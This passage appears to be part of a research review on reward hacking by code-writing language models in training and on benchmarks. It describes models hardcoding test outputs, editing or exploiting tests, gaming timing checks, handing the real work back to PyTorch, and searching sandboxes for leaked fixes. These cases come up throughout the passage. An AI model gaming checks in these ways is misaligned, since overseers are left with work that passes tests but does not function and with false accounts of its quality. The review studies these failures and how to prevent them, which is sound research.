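It is less clear that exploiting stopped the smaller model from learning, because the model may have been too weak to learn even without a loophole. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, saw rewards level off quickly in Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They think these models could solve only a limited number of the tasks, and don't mention exploiting as a cause. Small size doesn't always prevent learning, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, successfully trained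 a model with eight billion parameters after fine-tuning it on 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels.

### Training with and without an exploit check

Liu and colleagues also ran the clearest comparison among these projects. Their exploit check records which kernels run and rejects an answer if none of the model's kernels do. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with and without the check, then tested both versions with the check on. The share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 steps in the version trained without the check, but kept rising in the version trained with it.

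Exploits scored zero in the test, so they didn't inflate either result. The model trained without the check may have plateaued because it learned less, because it kept trying exploits in the test instead of using skills it had, or both. The researchers describe a score that levelled off and don't mention a fall, so nothing suggests that the model lost skill. The comparison appears to rest on one run with the check and one without.

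In the run with the check, the share of answers at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stalled after about 100 steps. The model often wrote a kernel for a trivial part of the program and left the rest to PyTorch. In one example, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time on the chip. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from reward hacking, although Baronio and colleagues had classed very similar behaviour as reward hacking.

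The reward explains why a model would learn to do this. A correct answer earned one point plus its speed relative to PyTorch, with the speed term capped at 3. An answer that matched PyTorch's speed earned 2.0, and one that was 1.2 times as fast earned 2.2. If the faster answer was less than 91% as likely to be correct as the one that matched PyTorch, it earned less on average.

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, but stabilizing it didn't raise the ceiling on the stricter target. They then added a bonus of up to one point for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, and excluded from training any answer with a share below 30%. Under this reward, an answer that was 1.2 times as fast and spent 86% of its running time in the model's kernels would earn about 3.1, while the lazy answer would still earn about 2.0. Performance on the stricter target then improved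 substantially. The model hadn't been at the limit of its ability, so the original reward had kept it from learning more, even though the check was catching outright exploits.

A rise in correctness can hide the same problem in a much stronger model. Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 to write kernels with two safeguards: a program that confirmed that each kernel could run, and a second model that looked for known tricks. On 264 test tasks, the share of correct kernels rose by 33 percentage points, but the share that beat PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up programs automatically, rose by only 7. The researchers note that their reward gave little weight to speed. A correct kernel that matched the compiler earned 0.55, and one that was twice as fast earned 0.77. They report no run without the safeguards, so their results don't show how much harm exploiting would have done.

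An exploit can also make a model look far better than it is. In an early version of *CUDA-L1*, a project by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), 82 of the model's 250 programs did work that the clock didn't measure, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The researchers corrected the clock, had another model inspect any sudden jump in reward, and limited how much a single high reward could count. The final model's average speedup was 3.1-fold and its median was 1.4-fold. The drop from 18 to 3.1 is mostly a correction to the measurement, so it isn't evidence of lost skill. The final scores may not reflect held-out performance, because the exploits had appeared on the same 250 tasks.

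The table shows how much several models improved when their developers used safeguards of this kind.

| Model and source | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, Baronio and colleagues | Attempts that produced a correct kernel | 11% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues | Correct and at least as fast as PyTorch | 8.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues | Correct and at least 1.2 times as fast | 5.6% | 20.0% |
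| CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues | Median speedup | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5, Tehrani and colleagues | Correct kernels | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5, Tehrani and colleagues | Faster than PyTorch's compiler | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 41.8% | 56.4% |

Developers mostly publish successes. Baronio and colleagues give their failed seven-billion-parameter model only a few sentences, and a project whose model never stopped exploiting its reward might not lead to a paper. Published results therefore probably overstate how well skills survive in large runs. They may also overrepresent dramatic exploits, because these help justify a new safeguard.

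### Does exploiting take skill?

Baronio and colleagues think that models typically exploit the reward when a task is too hard for them, whereas the Qwen team saw new exploits appear as its model improved. Both can be true. A weak model's honest attempts nearly always fail, so even a crude exploit earns more reward. As a model improves, it earns more from honest work, but it can also find exploits it would have missed before.

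The seven-billion-parameter model needed almost no knowledge of kernels for its exploit, because it only had to reuse a program from its own prompt. The timing exploit in CUDA-L1 required more skill. The model had to know how a graphics chip can run several jobs at once, which good GPU programmers also use to make programs faster. So some exploits require part of the skill that the training is meant to build, but using them doesn't necessarily improve that skill. The CUDA-L1 exploit left the real speed unchanged.

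The evidence that stronger models find subtler exploits is weaker than it looks. Developers close the obvious loopholes first, so later exploits tend to be less obvious whether or not the model has improved. The Qwen team's model was also becoming more capable and getting more practice at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, found several similar routes to the original code. The exploits Tehrani and colleagues list from their project also include crude ones, such as a kernel that only copies a finished result.

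A more skilled model does not necessarily exploit its reward more often. Liu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with their check in place. As training went on, the model got better at writing kernels, while exploits fell from about 20% of its answers to about 3%. Whether exploits earned reward seems to have mattered more here than the model's ability to find them.

An open loophole may also do more harm to a stronger model, because developers prefer to train on tasks that the model can sometimes do, where an exploit competes directly with correct solutions. For example, He and colleagues tried each task four times with the untrained model. Of the 6,000 tasks they kept, the model had solved about 5,000 at least once but not every time.

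### A basic skill that collapsed

Zhang and colleagues describe a skill that broke down completely during training, though not because of an exploit. In some office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, the agent had to write its commands in a fixed format, and the software rejected any command that broke the format. A language model that helped to grade the results barely penalised these errors. At step 93, one rollout received the full reward even though the software had rejected commands 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, every rollout on these tasks contained rejected commands, and the errors affected 94% of turns. The reward then collapsed.

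This looks like lost skill, because before training the model completed 60% of the tasks in a similar test in all three attempts, which required working commands. The errors weren't a shortcut, since a rejected command does nothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to lenient grading, which let a bad habit survive in rollouts that earned high rewards. Unstable training may also have contributed, since the same kind of failure appeared in another experiment when they trained on one type of task at a time.

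Neither a small penalty for each error nor shorter attempts prevented another collapse. Training stayed stable only after the researchers made the first badly formatted command end the attempt with no reward. After each collapse, they restarted from a copy of the model saved earlier, so nobody found out whether the damaged model could have relearned the format, or how quickly.

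## What tests of finished coding agents show

Developers rarely publish how exploiting loopholes affected a model during training, but other researchers can test the model after its release. These tests cover much larger models than most experiments with planted loopholes do. They measure how often agents exploit loopholes and on which tasks, and some also measure how well the agents do the intended work. None of them compares the model with a copy trained without loopholes.

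### Ability and tendency

Some researchers give the agent one set of tests and hide another. The score on the hidden tests measures ability, much like held-out performance in a training run. The gap between the visible and hidden scores is harder to interpret, because both exploits and honest mistakes widen it.

Some benchmarks use tasks that can't be passed honestly, for example because a test contradicts the instructions. Every pass is an exploit, so the pass rate reflects both the agent's tendency to exploit tests and its skill at doing so. It doesn't measure skill at the intended task, since a perfect programmer who followed the instructions would score zero.

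Researchers can also remove every leaked answer and record whether the agent still looks for one. The search can't succeed, so this measures only the agent's tendency to look. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect each exploit.

### Passing the visible tests only

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible and hidden tests on 30 large programming tasks. The smallest takes about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating-system kernel, about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test may need both in one query. If $s_v$ and $s_h$ are the shares of visible and hidden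 tests that the program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_v - s_h.$$

Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still had a gap of 43 to 48 points when it ran Claude Opus 4.6. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had one. The gap was also larger on longer tasks, reaching at most 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

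Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. But when visible scores are all near 100%, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, so it shrinks mostly because more capable models write better programs. When the researchers read some of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a result that an honest programmer of limited ability could have produced.

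Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. They conclude that the agent could do this work but had no incentive to. That would be displaced skill, although harder visible tests can also narrow the gap by lowering the visible score. The gap grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents couldn't do the work.

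The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software that managed the run used the visible score as its proxy reward, so it kept the table and discarded the better program. The model can't have lost any skill, because its weights never changed.

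### Problems with faulty or contradictory tests

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. On nine ambiguous problems, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement, so an honest attempt will often fail. People reviewed every solution that a language model or an automatic check had flagged.

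| Result | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problems: honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Clear problems: stored answers or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Clear problems: partial solution that relies on patterns in the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous problems: stored answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

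The partial solutions include programs that solve small inputs properly and print zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude Code's reward hacking rate on the clear problems from about 2% to 23%.

Another comparison covered seven models with identical tools: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5, plus o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Sonnet 3.7 had a far higher exploitation rate than the others on the clear problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than Sonnet 3.7 on the ambiguous ones.

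Hidden tests did not reliably identify exploits. In three cases, a partial solution from Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test. In other cases, a legitimate program failed a hidden test because it was too slow or did not handle an unusual input.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such conflicts on purpose by altering the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. They either changed one expected value or added a test that contradicted another. They told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report if a test was wrong. The models tested were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3-Coder.

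GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%.

Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's exploit rate on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. The same changes in wording made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores on the original tasks. An agent can therefore exploit tests far less often while its measured ability stays about the same. Letting agents hand a faulty task to a person lowered GPT-5's exploit rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%.

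Impossible tasks can't reveal displaced skill, because they have no honest success for an exploit to replace.

### Looking for answers that aren't there

Gui used 20 real tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, all of which can be solved without cheating. Eight models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, tried each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The agents could read the code and plan a fix but not change anything. Gui had removed all later project history and blocked the network. Searching for a later version of the code or for the hidden tests counted as an attempt to cheat. Ordinary browsing of the project's history and remembering a fix from training didn't count.

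The agents usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. On two of the easier tasks, one of which was to correct an email address, no model searched.

Gui measures a task's difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts. The tasks rated hardest are therefore ones that models sometimes solve, since a task they always fail would show no variation. These are the tasks where an exploit would compete with honest successes during training.

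In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to fetch the fix for a video decoder, found every route blocked, and then worked out a fix from the code. Because the model could still analyze the code when its search failed, its skill looks displaced rather than eroded. But Gui doesn't report how often the final fixes were correct, so the run shows only that this can happen.

Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that leaked the answers. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Every model had the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them probably come from their training. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning included the idea that benchmarks often copy a project as it was at an earlier date and that the copy may still contain the fix. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Coder-Next learned to retrieve fixes, so training can produce this behavior.

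However, Gui trained no models and presents no evidence about how the developers trained theirs. A model could also learn to search for fixes from articles about leaky benchmarks, or from the habit of checking whether somebody has already fixed a bug. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one kind of flagged search, on one task, and Gui considers that search legitimate engineering. Its developer may have sealed its training environments or separately trained it not to cheat.

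To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model, one in leaky environments and one in sealed ones, and then run both in Gui's sandbox. If only the copy trained in leaky environments searched for answers, the explanation would be right.

### When the honest route gets longer

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures agents' ability to solve tasks and their tendency to take shortcuts on the same tasks. Each task has an honest solution and a possible shortcut. In one, the agent has to find certain records in a large log, but they are already listed in a nearby file that the instructions don't mention. Thaman checked whether each result was correct and separately recorded whether the agent had used a shortcut.

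Every task also has a harder version with the same shortcuts. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the harder one. All 13 models exploited more often on the harder tasks. These are five of them:

| Model | Correct results | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
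| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

This is better evidence about difficulty than a comparison between models, because it compares each model with itself. Chance could explain the increase for models with rates near zero, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but it is unlikely to explain the pattern across all 13 models.

Thaman also closed many of the shortcuts, for example by removing files the agents didn't need and protecting the scoring code. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of correct results hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. An o3 agent that had copied the list of records solved the same task honestly once the file was gone. That suggests the agents often took shortcuts on tasks they could have done honestly. The averages are weaker evidence, because some exploits, such as inventing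 results, had already failed the correctness check, so closing those shortcuts couldn't lower the success rate.

### Do abler models exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated environments with flawed proxy rewards. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

Whether more capable finished coding agents exploit more depends on the test. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally exploited impossible tasks more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models exploited less. Thaman found that o3 had the highest exploit rate and the highest success rate of the five OpenAI models, but Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better than o3 without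 exploiting at all on the standard tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploiting is about 0.26, which is weak for so few models.

Part of the disagreement may come from how ability affects the opportunity to exploit. Suppose that an agent exploits only when its honest attempt fails. If it solves a share $a$ of tasks honestly and exploits on a share $e$ of the rest, its exploit rate is

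$$(1-a)\,e.$$

An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and exploits on 20% of the others has an exploit rate of 12%. A stronger agent that solves 90% and exploits on 60% of the others has a rate of only 6%, even though it exploits three times as often on the tasks it doesn't solve. On impossible tasks, where $a$ is zero, their rates would be 20% and 60%, so the two kinds of test would rank the agents in opposite orders. Gabor and colleagues raise the similar possibility, about their own results, that newer models may exploit as much as before but on harder tasks.

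Exploit rates differ widely between models in tests by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It runs agents through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. As of early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives exploit rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists more of the company's results, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of these estimates are imprecise; the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

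Two of the strongest current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have low rates of cheating on these tasks. This is consistent with the 2022 result, because Pan and colleagues studied agents trained on the flawed reward itself, whereas developers may have trained the newest coding models specifically not to cheat. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that has to free up storage deletes a file another team is using, which is harmful but wouldn't necessarily earn a reward in training. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public tests itself.

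A model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may cheat more often on difficult ones. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried an exploit in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks.

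### Why these comparisons can't show harm to skill

Even if exploiting in training erodes skill, the models that exploited most may not be the weakest programmers, because the models in these tests also differ in size, training data and safety training. Any of these can affect both how well a model programs and how often it exploits. For example, a large model that exploited heavily in training could still outperform a small one that never did.

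The exploit rate of a finished model is also a poor guide to how much it exploited in training. A developer might let a model exploit for weeks and then train it to stop. The finished model could have an exploit rate close to zero and still lack the skills it failed to learn while exploiting. Another model might start exploiting late in training, after it had learned to program well, and so keep its skill but use exploits instead.

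DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero come closest to a controlled comparison, because they share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero exploited far more often on all four kinds of task, and the confidence intervals for the two models' exploit rates don't overlap. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more exploiting, but calls the comparison observational. V3's fine-tuning, which R1-Zero lacks, may itself have discouraged exploits.

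R1-Zero produced correct results more often than V3, 81.2% compared with 77.8%. A result can count as correct even if the agent copied it, so this doesn't show that R1-Zero's skill survived. Its honest success rate could be anywhere from 67.3%, if all of its exploits produced correct results, to 81.2%, if none did. For V3 the range is 77.2% to 77.8%, so R1-Zero could be better or worse than V3 at doing the tasks honestly.

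Even if R1-Zero performed better, exploiting loopholes could still have kept it from learning more. Measuring how much it missed would require a baseline trained without loopholes, like the one in the LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B.
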